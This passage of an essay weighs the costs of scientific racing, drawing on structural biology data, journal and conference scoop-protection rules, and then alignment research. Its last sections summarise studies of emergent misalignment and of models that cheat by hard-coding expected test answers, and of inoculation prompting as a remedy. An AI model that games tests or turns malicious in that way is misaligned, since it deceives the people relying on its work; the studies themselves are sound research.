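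Users do get the weaker structure six months sooner. But even if the second team starts immediately, they get the better one in month 18 instead of month 12. Let *v* be the value of a month's use of the weaker structure, as a share of the value of a month's use of the better one. Rushing gains users 6*v* between months 6 and 12, and loses them 6(1 − *v*) between months 12 and 18. They are better off if

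6*v* > 6(1 − *v*)

which means that the weaker structure must be worth more than half as much as the better one. Counting the six extra months of work raises this threshold. If a month of work costs a fifth as much as a month's use of the better structure is worth, *v* must be above 0.6.

The value of a weaker structure depends on how many of its users need precision, as drug designers do. Joosten, Womack and colleagues point out in *Re-refinement from deposited X-ray data can deliver improved models for most PDB entries* (2009) that a researcher who wants to know whether a mutation causes a disease often needs only the mutation's location in the protein. If 60 percent of a structure's value comes from people who could use the weaker version just as well, and the others can't use it at all, *v* is 0.6.

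Better structures also usually take longer to arrive than in this example. Hill and Stein found that the first improvement on a structure came an average of 3.1 years after the original, and the best version 4.1 years after. If hurrying brings the first structure forward by *s* months, and the better one comes *L* months after it, users gain only if

*v* > 1 − *s*/*L*

With *s* at 6 months and *L* at 3.1 years, publishing the weaker structure early is worthwhile only if it is worth at least 84 percent as much as the better one. For Sibley's survey, *s* and *L* could both have been a year, in which case publishing half the survey early would have been worthwhile however little value it had.

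### Repairs without a new crystal

Some flaws in a protein structure are much easier to fix because they are in the model rather than the data. *PDB_REDO* describes an automated method for re-refining published models against the data that the original teams deposited. The method improved R-free, a measure of how well a model fits the data, in 67 percent of 15,034 structures, and required little human time.

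Both kinds of repair were needed early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In *Improving SARS-CoV-2 structures*, Croll, Williams and colleagues (2021) checked the first structures of the virus's proteins and found important errors they could correct in seven of them. One team had labelled chloride ions as zinc in the protein that packages the virus's genome. The archive released this structure on 11 March 2020, and Croll's co-authors wrote to the depositor on 24 March. The corrected version was available on 8 April.

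Another early structure, of an enzyme called the papain-like protease, was so blurred around three zinc atoms that Croll's group and another team, who each reworked it, could improve it only somewhat. A new structure at 1.6 ångströms resolution solved the problem.

Haste in crystallography seems to do harm mostly by leading teams to settle for poor crystals, so reworking old data probably can't repair most of the damage.

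### The cost of repeated work

To estimate how much competition lowers quality, Hill and Stein calculated how good the structures from universities and companies would have been if these teams had behaved like structural genomics groups. They then looked for the best structure of each protein that anyone had deposited. Later structures closed about 75 percent of the gap in quality. Some of this improvement might have happened even if the first teams had not rushed, because the best of several equally careful attempts is usually better than the first, and important proteins attract more attempts.

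Hill and Stein conclude that the main long-run cost of racing is the repeated work, because the field pays for a hasty structure and later for a careful one, when it could have paid for only the careful one. They assume the later structure costs about as much as a careful first one would have, so the waste is the cost of the hasty structure.

They put this cost at $120,000 in 2024 dollars, based on a 2017 report commissioned by the archive, and multiplied it by the number of repeats. The table shows the total, in billions of dollars, for different definitions of a repeat and different costs per repeat.

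| Structures counted | Number | At $80,000 each | At $120,000 each | At $160,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All repeats | 54,816 | 4.4 | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| Repeats that were not part of a race | 54,172 | 4.3 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| Those that improved on at least one protein in the structure | 20,420 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Those that improved on every protein in the structure | 18,963 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The introduction to Hill and Stein's paper gives a range of $2.3 to $6.6 billion since the archive's founding in 1971, based on a fixed cost of $120,000 and different definitions of a repeat. The wider range of $1.5 to $8.8 billion is also based on different costs. Their appendix reports somewhat higher counts for the two narrowest definitions, 23,318 and 21,793, which would raise the lowest estimate from $1.5 to $1.7 billion.

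These are large sums for science. Hill and Stein compare them with the Human Genome Project, which cost about $3 billion, and with the Protein Structure Initiative, which cost nearly $1 billion and gave rise to the structural genomics groups.

However, the cost per structure is uncertain. The 2017 report, as quoted in Hill and Stein's appendix, called the true costs "unknown" and assumed $100,000 per structure. The other estimates Hill and Stein found are higher, and one from 2003 goes up to $763,000 in today's money.

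But a repeat may cost less than a first attempt, because the second team can often look up the conditions in which the protein crystallised and use the first structure to help build its own. Suppose a hasty structure costs $120,000, a careful first one would have cost $150,000, and a careful repeat costs $90,000. The race then wastes $60,000, half the $120,000 that Hill and Stein would count. They acknowledge that this could make their figures too high.

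### Whether racing caused the repeats

A larger problem is that Hill and Stein attribute every repeat they count to racing. They suggest that without races, roughly 13 to 40 percent of spending in structural biology could have been avoided. But scientists have other reasons to solve a protein's structure again, such as seeing how it changes when a drug binds to it. *A Critical Look at the Crystal Structures of cAMP-Dependent Protein Kinases* examined 325 models from one family of enzymes and found no significant problems in the vast majority, so most were probably not made to fix bad ones.

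Hill and Stein's narrower definitions count only repeats that were better than the original, but a better repeat doesn't show that the second team set out to fix the first team's work. Of the 54,172 repeats that were not part of a race, 38 percent improved on at least one protein. If repeats were on average as good as first structures, about half would be better by chance. Many of the improvements could therefore be side effects of work that teams did for other reasons.

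X-ray sources, detectors and software have also become much better since 1971, so later teams would have improved on many early structures even if the original teams had taken all the time they wanted.

Attributing every later improvement to racing also fits poorly with Hill and Stein's finding that universities and companies did about as well as structural genomics groups on the least promising proteins, where competition was weakest. Racing can't be the reason somebody later improved on those structures.

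A better estimate would compare how often later teams improved on university structures and on structural genomics structures of the same age and potential, and would attribute only the difference to racing. If racing caused a quarter of the 18,963 full improvements, it cost about $570 million at $120,000 each; if it caused three quarters, it cost $1.7 billion. Nobody knows the right share, but 18,963 is probably closer to a maximum than a minimum, although it leaves out any teams that tried to repair a hasty structure and failed.

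Hill and Stein call their estimates conservative because the estimates leave out the harm done while users wait for a better structure. For example, a drug company may start late or work from a misleading model. Errors can also spread. Gao, Thorn and Thorn (2023) note in *Errors in structural biology are not the exception* that scientists use the archive's structures to design drugs and to train programs that predict how proteins fold. Croll and colleagues found a misaligned stretch of amino acids in an early model of the enzyme that copies the coronavirus's genome. The team that built the model had presumably carried the error over from models of the older SARS virus.

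### When speed matters most

The estimates also leave out the value of having a first structure sooner. Hill and Stein's comparison with structural genomics suggests that competition speeds up work on the most promising proteins by about four months. If a rushed structure wastes $120,000, users would have to value those four months of earlier access at $30,000 a month to offset the waste, not counting their longer wait for a better structure. For most proteins, nobody knows whether earlier access is worth that much to users.

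Earlier access to the structure of the COVID-19 virus's spike protein was almost certainly worth far more than any loss of quality. The virus uses this protein to enter cells, which makes it a key target for vaccines. The virus's genetic sequence became public on 10 January 2020, and Wrapp, Wang and colleagues (2020) posted the protein's structure online on 15 February, in *Cryo-EM Structure of the 2019-nCoV Spike in the Prefusion Conformation*. They used cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules with a beam of electrons and needs no crystal.

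Their structure had a resolution of 3.5 ångströms, much coarser than the 2.5 suggested for drug design. In July, *Distinct conformational states of SARS-CoV-2 spike protein* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reported one at 2.9 ångströms. *Imaging and visualizing SARS-CoV-2 in a new era for structural biology* later counted well over 100 structures of the spike or its parts, the best at 2.4 ångströms.

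Vaccine designers could use the first structure, from Wrapp and colleagues, despite its resolution. According to *Production of Clinical-Grade SARS-CoV-2 Spike Ferritin Nanoparticle Protein Immunogen by Transient Transfection*, one group started designing a vaccine without it when the genetic sequence came out, then used the structure to improve later versions.

Speed matters more when the need is urgent, because using a structure now is then worth more than using it later. In the example with the 3.0 ångström structure, suppose that use between months 6 and 12 is worth three times as much as use between months 12 and 18. The weaker structure then has to be worth only a quarter as much as the better one for the earlier release to break even. With so many teams working on the spike, better versions also arrived within months instead of years, so starting with a weak one did less harm.

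However, the spike protein is poor evidence that races for priority benefit users, since the pandemic was reason enough to hurry. Much of the speed also came from earlier work. Wrapp and colleagues held the protein in the right shape with two mutations, a method that had already worked on related viruses. In ordinary times, teams race for any protein that promises many citations, even if scientists will use its structure for decades and could easily wait four more months for it.

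Users can also get structures sooner without loss of quality. Teams normally keep a finished structure private for two to six months, until their paper appears. During the pandemic, many released theirs immediately, as Croll and colleagues describe. Doing this for other proteins could save users about as much time as competition seems to, though teams would have to show rivals their results before publishing.

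### The value of extra effort

Competition may also lead scientists to produce more. Hill and Stein think it probably encourages effort that benefits society, and that it may improve the selection of researchers if only the best are rewarded. They don't estimate either benefit, and they decline to say how much competition would be best.

There is little evidence on whether competition makes scientists work harder. The students in Tiokhin and Derex's experiment didn't work faster when they had a rival, and Hill and Stein's survey doesn't show whether scientists would.

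A rough calculation shows how much extra work would offset the waste. The narrowest count of repeats, 18,963, is about 15 percent of the 128,876 X-ray structures in the archive. Suppose all of these repeats were due to racing, and each wasted the full cost of a structure. The field would break even on the number of structures if at least 15 percent of the archive existed only because competition made scientists work longer for the same pay. With the broadest count, the share would need to be 43 percent.

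This calculation does not include the burden of the extra hours on the scientists who work them. The extra hours may also harm science, since Hill and Stein cite a concern that competition leaves researchers too little time to think, read and talk to colleagues.

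## Rules that reduce the reward for haste

Journals and conferences can reduce the reward for haste without trying to stop scientists from competing. In Hill and Stein's model, a team stops work sooner when second place is rewarded much less than first, when a rival is more likely, or when each month of delay lowers its chance of winning by a larger amount. Several rules, some in use and some only proposed, change one or more of these conditions.

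### Protection for scooped papers

Being scooped reduces a paper's citations mostly because the paper ends up in a less prominent journal. A journal can reduce this loss with scoop protection, a promise not to reject a paper because a similar one appeared shortly before. The non-profit publisher PLOS introduced such a policy at its selective journal *PLOS Biology* in 2018 and extended it to all its journals in 2020, according to PLOS's *making strides in research reporting* (2021). Before 2020, PLOS says, most of its other journals protected a paper only against similar ones published after it was submitted, while *PLOS ONE* had never judged papers on novelty.

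Under the terms in PLOS's *Complementary Research*, a rival's paper or preprint does not count against a manuscript if it came out after submission or in the six months before. A journal may extend the six-month period further back if the authors posted a preprint of the same version of their manuscript during those six months. The authors must cite and discuss the rival's paper, but they may stress that they worked independently.

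A six-month limit for submitting after a rival publishes gives enough time to teams that had nearly finished, such as crystallographers who had already deposited a structure, but not to those with a year or more of work left. The limit also discourages copying, since few teams could start a difficult project after reading a rival's paper and submit their own within six months, though a copyist could if the work is quick. PLOS Biology's *Journal Information* invites papers that confirm or replicate a recent advance, so a team can submit even if it started after its rival published.

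The policy raises the credit for second place. If it removed the part of the penalty for finishing second that comes from the journal, second place would earn 96 percent as much credit as first, instead of 80 percent. In the worked example of Hill and Stein's model, a team with an even chance of having a rival would then work for 2.2 years instead of 1.8, and quality would rise from 0.83 to 0.89, close to the 0.91 that a team without a rival reaches.

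The real effect is probably much smaller, because *PLOS Biology*'s policy doesn't help a scooped team get into *Science* or *Nature*. The policy can also reduce haste only if scientists believe in the protection while they are still working. Structural biologists surveyed by Hill and Stein in 2019, a year after *PLOS Biology* introduced it, greatly overestimated the citation penalty for being scooped.

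The policy has at least helped some teams. *Sometimes you're the scooper, and sometimes you get scooped* (Kim and Corn, 2018) describes a case from both sides. Kim's group published first, and Corn's submitted its paper to *PLOS Biology* days later. PLOS also reports that its editors have considered scooped studies and found them thorough and of high quality. But a team that submits days after its rival has already done the work, so these cases don't show that the policy led anyone to work more carefully. Better evidence would be longer projects or more reliable results in fields after their main journals adopted scoop protection.

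Scoop protection could also draw more teams into the same project, because the team that finishes second loses less. This happens in the version of the worked example where teams choose how much to invest. For the project with a potential of 2, when the credit for second place increases from 80 to 96 percent, the chance that both teams start it rises from 41 to 49 percent. Quality still improves, from 0.81 to 0.89, but more work is duplicated. Whether the extra duplication is a loss depends on how much the field needs a second result as a check.

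### What simulations suggest

In simulations by Tiokhin and colleagues, rewarding second results weakened the pressure towards smaller samples. To see why, suppose a careful laboratory wins 30 percent of its races against a careless one. If only the winner gets credit, the careless laboratory gets more than twice as much, and young scientists will tend to copy its habits or be hired because they already share them. If second place gets 80 percent as much credit as first, the careless laboratory gets only 9 percent more, and a small penalty for errors could cancel its advantage.

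Longer set-up times for studies also helped in the simulations, because cutting the sample then saves a smaller share of the total time. Tiokhin and colleagues conclude that reforms requiring more work at the start, such as preregistration (recording a plan before collecting data), may encourage better research.

However, making projects more expensive to start can leave good ones undone. In Hill and Stein's model, doubling the cost of starting the project with a potential of 2 lowers each team's chance of starting from 64 to 34 percent. A team that starts is then less likely to face a rival, so it reaches a quality of 0.85 instead of 0.81. But the chance that neither team starts rises from 13 to 44 percent.

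More surprisingly, large rewards for negative results led to smaller samples in the simulations. A small study often misses a real effect, but a scientist loses nothing by missing it if a negative result earns as much as a positive one. This is a difficulty for the many reformers who want journals to publish more negative results so that readers see failures as well as successes.

Suppose a study takes ten days to set up, plus one day per observation. A sample of 25 detects a real effect 30 percent of the time, and a sample of 50 detects it 55 percent of the time. In 2,100 days, a scientist can finish 60 of the smaller studies or 35 of the larger ones. If all the effects are real, the smaller studies produce about 18 positive results and the larger ones about 19, so a scientist who gets credit only for positive results gains nothing by choosing the smaller sample. If negative results earn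 the same credit as positive ones, the scientist gets credit for all 60 of the smaller studies but only 35 of the larger ones, and so has a reason to choose the smaller sample.

A journal could accept negative results only from studies large enough to have had a good chance of finding an effect. Leaving all negative results unpublished would be a poor alternative, because Pfeiffer and Hoffmann's study of yeast proteins suggests that selective publication may do more than careless work to make findings on popular topics unreliable.

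Tiokhin and colleagues also warn that faster decisions by journals could encourage worse research. If a scientist waits for a decision before starting the next study, the wait, like set-up, adds the same amount of time whatever the sample size. With ten days of set-up and a 90-day wait, cutting the sample from 50 to 25 shortens the total time per study by 17 percent, compared with 36 percent when the wait is ten days. This effect is probably weaker in practice, since most scientists begin their next project while a journal is reviewing the last.

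Slow review may also discourage haste by making a race depend more on luck. A team gains less from finishing a month early if one slow reviewer can delay its paper by three. In the worked example, the rivals' start times differ by up to half a year. If luck in review had the same effect as doubling that range, a month's delay would lower a team's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points instead of 4, and teams would work for 2.0 years instead of 1.8. This benefit doesn't justify slowing journals down, because readers would wait longer for every paper, including those no one raced to publish.

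### Acceptance before the results

A registered report is a paper that a journal reviews before the researchers collect their data. If the reviewers approve the question and methods, the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the researchers follow their plan. Tiokhin and Derex published their experiment with coloured tiles as a registered report.

Once a journal has accepted a team's plan for a study, it won't reject the finished paper because a rival published first. This protects the team during data collection, when it would otherwise be most tempted to cut corners. The team also can't save time by collecting less data, because the reviewers have already approved the sample size. That requirement keeps scientists from earning easy credit for negative results from studies that were too small to find anything.

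Reviewing a plan takes time, though, and a rival who skips review can get ahead. In the worked example, a three-month review would lower the team's chance of finishing first by about 12 percentage points. A team might hurry its plan to compensate, which would move some of the race to the planning stage. The team also has to show its idea to reviewers, who may include competitors.

Registered reports suit experiments that researchers can specify in advance. They would do less for crystallography, where a team can commit to a method for building and checking its model but can't promise to grow a good crystal. A journal could require a minimum resolution, but then a team with a poor crystal would again risk having nothing to publish. So far, the case for registered reports as a remedy for racing rests mainly on reasoning and simulations, which are weaker evidence than a comparison of real projects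 would be.

### Preprints and the finish line

A preprint is a paper posted online before a journal has reviewed it. Preprints could relieve the pressure on a team that has finished its work, because posting gives the work a public date. If a reviewer then takes four months or asks for another experiment, a rival can't take priority in the meantime. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, say they want authors to have the "date-stamp" of a public preprint.

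But a team that is still working gets no such relief, because its rivals can also post as soon as they finish. The race now ends on the day of posting instead of the day of publication. Posting a preprint is like publishing in a journal with almost no delay, so the arguments against very fast journals apply to it as well. Luck in review no longer affects who is first, so each extra month of work reduces a team's chance of winning by more than it did before. A team can also post before doing the checks that reviewers would have demanded.

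Authors can revise a preprint, which might let a team claim priority early and then finish the work carefully. This works best when readers will accept a correction and the team still has a reason to make one. If the first version earns most of the credit, the team may prefer to start a new project, especially when improving the old work would require growing a new crystal, as it can in crystallography.

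Journal rules affect whether preprints increase or reduce the pressure to rush. PLOS protects authors against rival preprints as well as rival papers, so a rival's early posting is less of a threat. But it offers to extend this protection beyond six months only to authors who posted the same version that they submit. A team that posts a rough draft and then spends a year improving it may therefore lose the extra protection.

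It is unclear whether preprints make researchers more or less careful overall. They probably help most in the months after a project is complete, but the harm that Hill and Stein measured seems to come from earlier decisions, such as settling for a poor crystal.

### Concurrent work at machine-learning conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at conferences with fixed deadlines. The three best known are the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Each gives authors some protection from recent papers, which the organisers call concurrent or contemporaneous work.

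The 2025 and 2026 rules differ in how far back they reach and how they treat preprints. ICLR's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the 2025 window as four months, although the dates it lists, 1 July to 1 October 2024, are only three months apart. ICML's 2025 window was also four months, and both conferences shortened theirs to two months for 2026. NeurIPS used a fixed cutoff of 1 March in both years, and its 2026 paper deadline was 6 May.

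| Conference | Papers that count as concurrent | Preprints |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | Published in the four months before the deadline (three by the dates given) | Authors may be excused for not knowing them |
| ICLR 2026 | Published in the two months before the deadline | Authors need not compare their work with them, however old they are |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Online after 1 March 2025 | Same rule as for published papers |
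| NeurIPS 2026 | Online after 1 March 2026 | Same rule as for published papers |
| ICML 2025 | Public for less than four months | Same window; judgement needed on whether authors should discuss them |
| ICML 2026 | Public for less than two months | Same window; judgement needed on whether authors should discuss them |

These rules increase the credit for finishing second by protecting a paper's chance of acceptance. ICLR tells reviewers that they can't reject a paper for lacking a comparison with concurrent work or with a preprint. NeurIPS likewise promises not to reject a paper on the basis of such a comparison, but it requires more of authors in 2026 than it did in 2025. They must now cite and discuss concurrent work and, where feasible, compare it with their own experimentally. A rival's late paper can therefore still give a team more work just before the deadline.

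A two-month window also leaves gaps, because the three conferences' deadlines are about three to four months apart. Suppose a rival posted a preprint on 15 February 2026, after the ICML deadline, while a team was planning to submit the same result to NeurIPS in May. NeurIPS would treat the preprint as earlier work because it appeared before 1 March. A four-month window would have covered it. The gap matters less at ICLR, which exempts papers that have appeared only as preprints.

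The organisers also try to prevent authors from abusing the protection. NeurIPS counts any paper that influenced a submission as earlier work, whatever its date, and checks submissions very similar to concurrent work more closely for plagiarism. ICML treats an author's other submissions to the same conference as earlier work, so that authors can't split one finding into several papers and call them concurrent.

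No conference can guarantee that a second paper will be read or cited as often as the first. This may matter more in machine learning than in structural biology, because researchers can read and build on a preprint long before a conference accepts it. NeurIPS set its 2026 decisions for 24 September, when a rival's preprint from early March would have been public for more than six months. The second team can post its own preprint before the decision, but it can't recover the attention the first has already received.

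### Agreeing to publish together

Rival teams can also agree to release their results on the same day. If readers then divide the credit equally, neither team gains by finishing first, and in Hill and Stein's model both spend as much time on the project as they would without a rival. Such an agreement doesn't require a journal to adopt a new policy.

To make such an agreement, the teams have to know about each other, and finding out is risky because a team that contacts a possible rival reveals what it is working on and may prompt an unhurried rival to rush. A trusted third party could help, such as an editor who learns that two groups are preparing the same paper. In structural biology, the archive's list of unreleased entries could also bring teams together. If Irvine and Leiden had agreed on a common release date when they deposited their structures, neither would have scooped the other.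 But both had finished their models by then, and an agreement encourages more careful work only if the teams make it earlier or start out expecting to make one.

The teams also have to trust each other to wait. Suppose two teams in the worked example plan to release their work after 2.4 years, and each expects 90 percent of a winner's credit, which is the average of the credit for first and second place. If one team released a month early, its work would lose less than 1 percent of its quality, but the team's credit would rise by 11 percent. The plan for joint papers on cold fusion failed in a similar way.

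Teams can make cheating harder by submitting their papers to the same journal, which can hold one until the other is ready. But if one team is much slower, readers may wait months for a result that already exists, and a third team may publish in the meantime. The two teams should also avoid exchanging results until both have finished their analyses, because one may adjust its answer to match the other's, making their agreement less useful as a check.

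## What this implies for crowded alignment subtopics

No published study seems to have measured whether racing makes alignment research worse. Hill and Stein's survey covered ten fields, but not machine learning. The closest experiment is about building AI systems rather than studying them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe ways of developing AI in a game where the unsafe way was faster. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe way. Haste may therefore be worst in teams that know they are losing, something crystallographers rarely know. But this is weak evidence about research quality, because accepting a danger in a game is very different from skipping a control experiment.

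Without direct evidence, the best option is to check whether alignment resembles structural biology in the ways that matter. Hill and Stein name three conditions for another field to show similar results. Researchers must agree beforehand on which projects are promising, or they won't crowd into the same ones. Coming second must carry a penalty, and quality must come from steady work, so that stopping early lowers it. Their argument also relies on two features of structural biology that other fields may lack: rivals can't see each other's progress, and repairing a rushed result takes nearly as much work as producing it.

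### Three sets of parallel results

Alignment researchers have several times reached similar results at about the same time. In one case, two groups used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a language model's internal activity into separate features, each ideally standing for one recognisable concept. In September 2023 a group that included Hoagy Cunningham and Lee Sharkey posted a preprint applying the method to small open models. Anthropic published a longer study of a one-layer model about three weeks later. Sharkey and others had posted early results in December 2022, so the preprint was not rushed out in a few weeks.

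Sparse autoencoders later disappointed many of their supporters. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that the method did worse than a much simpler tool at detecting harmful requests. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told the podcaster Wiblin that year that sparse autoencoders had been the field's biggest bet and had not lived up to initial expectations. The disappointment was mostly about how useful the features were in practice, which a few more months of work on either 2023 paper might not have revealed.

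Another cluster followed the discovery of emergent misalignment in February 2025. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained it further on a small set of examples) to write insecure code, and found that it also became malicious in unrelated conversations. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) cites later studies that found the same effect with many other narrow datasets. Three follow-ups came out within about a week in June 2025. Edward Turner's group looked for small models that showed the effect clearly, James Chua's group studied models that reason in writing before they answer, and OpenAI searched inside a model for features that control the effect.

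All three groups found that training on bad medical advice could make a model broadly malicious, but they otherwise asked different questions. Turner's and Chua's papers also share an author, Mia Taylor. Hill and Stein count two projects as a race only if the teams share no members, so they would not count these two.

The best-documented case is inoculation prompting. A model trained on programming solutions that cheat by hard-coding the answers the tests expect learns to cheat too. If every training example also includes an instruction to cheat, the model mostly writes honest code once the instruction is removed. Both groups that studied the technique think this works because the instruction already makes the model cheat, so training changes the model itself less.

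Tan's group mainly asked whether a model could learn one trait without another. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When later prompted without the instruction, the model answered in English but often still used capitals. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) worked with small open models in *Inoculation Prompting* and focused on whether the technique preserves useful skills. For example, they taught models to solve mathematics problems without teaching them to agree with a user's wrong answer.

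The groups learned of each other late in their research. According to their joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, they decided that merging no longer made sense. They instead adopted the name that Tan's group had proposed and released their papers together in October 2025. Each paper credits the other as concurrent work. Both also credit a paper by Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, which applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards instead of examples. Wichers and Azarbal are authors of both that paper and the one from Wichers's group, so it did not come from a separate rival.

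The comments under the announcement revealed differences between the two main papers. One of Tan's co-authors thought an instruction to misbehave would work poorly if only half of the examples misbehaved, since a similar mismatch had weakened the technique in their experiments, but Wichers had found it worked well on such a mixture. Other readers worried that using the instruction with well-behaved examples would teach a model to ignore instructions. Wichers at first found no sign of this, then tested more models, found it did happen with one of two datasets, and updated the paper.

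Teams that start from the same earlier paper and work at an ordinary pace will often finish at about the same time, so the dates in these cases do not show that anybody hurried.

### Agreement on what is promising

Alignment researchers agree enough that they crowd into the same topics. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that gathers around a few clusters instead of spreading its efforts more widely. Its example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to understand a model from its internal workings. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the surge of interest in it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Newcomers can also consult the same overview of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which sorts about 800 links into lists to help them see their options, the standing criticisms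 and what has not worked.

But researchers disagree about whether the crowded subtopics deserve so much attention. Hendrycks called the surge of interest misguided, and Nanda told Wiblin that his own subfield was probably too popular compared with other alignment research. Hill and Stein's condition requires researchers to agree about a project's potential and to forecast it accurately, and the history of sparse autoencoders suggests that alignment researchers sometimes can't forecast it accurately.

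Researchers crowd into a subtopic they expect to be important whether or not they are right, but the harm is different if they are wrong. In structural biology, the proteins with the worst first structures were the ones most important to get right. If an alignment subtopic turns out not to matter, errors in its papers matter less, and the main loss is researchers' time.

Agreement also tends to come later than in crystallography. Crystallographers could see years in advance that an important protein had no solved structure, but few people expected emergent misalignment, so there was little to race for. Once Betley's group had published, the next steps were fairly obvious, such as trying other datasets and models and looking for the cause and a cure. The condition therefore holds much better for follow-ups than for discoveries that open a subtopic. A single paper can also prompt many teams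 to start work at once, so rivals in a follow-up may start closer together than crystallographers do. In Hill and Stein's model, each week of delay then hurts a team more.

### The penalty for coming second

Nobody has measured how much being scooped harms an alignment researcher. People in machine learning evidently think it does some harm, since Transformer lists the fear of being scooped among their reasons for posting preprints instead of waiting for journals.

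The penalty for being scooped may be smaller in alignment than in structural biology, where scooped papers lost citations mostly because they ended up in less prominent journals. Many alignment researchers publish on preprint servers and on LessWrong, a web forum, where no editor can reject a paper for being second. The leading machine-learning conferences also give some protection to recent parallel work.

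Readers may still give the first paper more attention. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before the conference. If readers discuss a finding for a week and then move on, a team that publishes in the second week could lose more than a scooped crystallographer does.

The inoculation announcement thanks everyone involved for putting impact ahead of personal credit. This is some evidence that priority matters less in alignment, where many researchers want a problem solved more than they want to solve it themselves. But it comes from a case that went well. The shared release had already removed most of the penalty for being scooped, and anyone who resented sharing the credit would probably not have said so in a joint announcement.

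The penalty for being scooped probably also depends on who loses the race, as it did in structural biology, where novices suffered most. Applications to MATS, which trains new alignment researchers, have grown about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer reports that getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. An applicant with one unfinished project has more to lose from a rival's paper than an established researcher does.

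Researchers inside AI companies face a different risk, which is that their employer may not let them publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff looked for unflattering implications in papers as part of a large review process, and that this affected which projects people were willing to take on. Researchers who may never get permission to publish have less reason to race for credit, but the same review can also block a useful second result.

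Some alignment researchers would hurry even if they had no rivals. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect artificial general intelligence within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing. That urgency may be reasonable, and scoop protection would do little to slow them down.

### Whether more time makes the work better

Much of the quality of an alignment experiment comes from steady work, such as repeating training runs, because two runs on the same data can give different results. Suppose a model's share of malicious answers varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If a team runs each of two methods once, the difference between them has a standard error of about 7 points, so the team can detect only a large effect. With ten runs of each method, the standard error falls to 2.2 points.

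More time also lets a team try more models and prompts, which matters because small changes can have large effects. When Tan's group trained models on insecure code, inoculation prompts mentioning "malice" prevented almost all of the broader misalignment, while prompts mentioning only "evil" worked somewhat less well. A team that tried only one prompt could easily have misjudged the technique.

An extra month would improve a paper less reliably when its quality depends on having the right idea than when the remaining work is more runs and more controls. A team can repeat an experiment a hundred times without noticing that it measures the wrong thing. In the more theoretical parts of alignment, a team may find a proof in an afternoon or never find one. Hill and Stein write that their prediction about quality may fail in fields where quality comes from chance breakthroughs. The prediction could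 still partly hold, because a team that fears a rival can settle for a weaker idea, just as a crystallographer can settle for a mediocre crystal.

### What rivals can see

Alignment researchers usually know more about each other's work than crystallographers do. The field is small, and much of it is in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where many researchers share offices, friends and homes, according to Transformer. Samuel Marks, a co-author of Wichers's paper, gave feedback on Tan's paper, though its acknowledgments don't show when.

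Even so, the inoculation groups found out about each other too late to merge. Outsiders probably hear about projects even later than these groups, which had friends in common. According to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, one reason alignment researchers outside universities give for not publishing in traditional venues is that everyone they want to talk to already works with them. A newcomer or a university team may therefore know as little about its rivals as a crystallographer does, while a researcher who shares an office with other alignment researchers hears about most projects.

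AI companies are a large exception to the field's openness. Transformer reports that around 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what their staff could publish or post. An outside group working on a problem that needs no special access can't easily find out whether a company has already solved it.

The same closeness that helps researchers avoid surprises can make their results less useful as checks on each other's work. Danchev and colleagues found that biological claims replicated less often when a few scientists had contributed to most of the papers. Alignment subtopics may have the same weakness. Some authors appear on more than one inoculation paper, and several of the people who discovered emergent misalignment went on to study how to prevent it. They know the subject well, but a mistake in how they measure misalignment could spread through all of their papers.

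### The cost of repair

The comparison with structural biology is weakest on how hard it is to correct flawed work. Someone who doubts a fine-tuning experiment may need only the code, the data and a rented computer to redo it, rather than a new crystal. Both inoculation papers came with code.

*Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* shows how much such a check can achieve. It reran or extended seven setups based on the two papers to test whether a model trained on examples that all contain the same sentence learns to show its new behaviour only when it sees that sentence. If so, the bad behaviour fades when researchers remove the sentence for the test, but the good behaviour may fade too. The technique would then seem to have selectively blocked the bad behaviour, when it had partly just made all the new behaviour depend on the sentence.

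To check this, the rerun replaced the inoculation prompt with irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about Venus. An irrelevant sentence partly or completely suppressed a trait in some setups but not in others. The rerun also used thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt, so that the model could not rely on one sentence. This usually restored the wanted trait but often brought back the unwanted one as well. At least some of the apparent benefit of inoculation therefore seems to come from changing the prompt between training and testing. How much depends on the setup, and the rerun could not determine the exact amount.

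Haste does not obviously explain the problem. Both original groups had tested control prompts, and Wichers's group had found that irrelevant changes had a much smaller effect than inoculation. Having two papers did not expose the problem, because both groups used the same basic method of adding an instruction in training and removing it for the test.

The rerun was also not thorough enough to replace the original experiments, though a limited check like this can reveal a possible problem without settling the question. It used weaker models, trained most of them only once, and had trouble reproducing two of Wichers's setups. On a persuasion task, the model scored about 0.32 before any training, compared with about 0.08 in the original paper, probably because of small differences in the prompts.

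Other researchers have tested the technique in new conditions. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* applied it to three models with 6.9 billion parameters each, which is small by current standards. Two of the models had been pretrained on text chosen to encourage good behaviour. The technique and this pretraining did not measurably interfere with each other.

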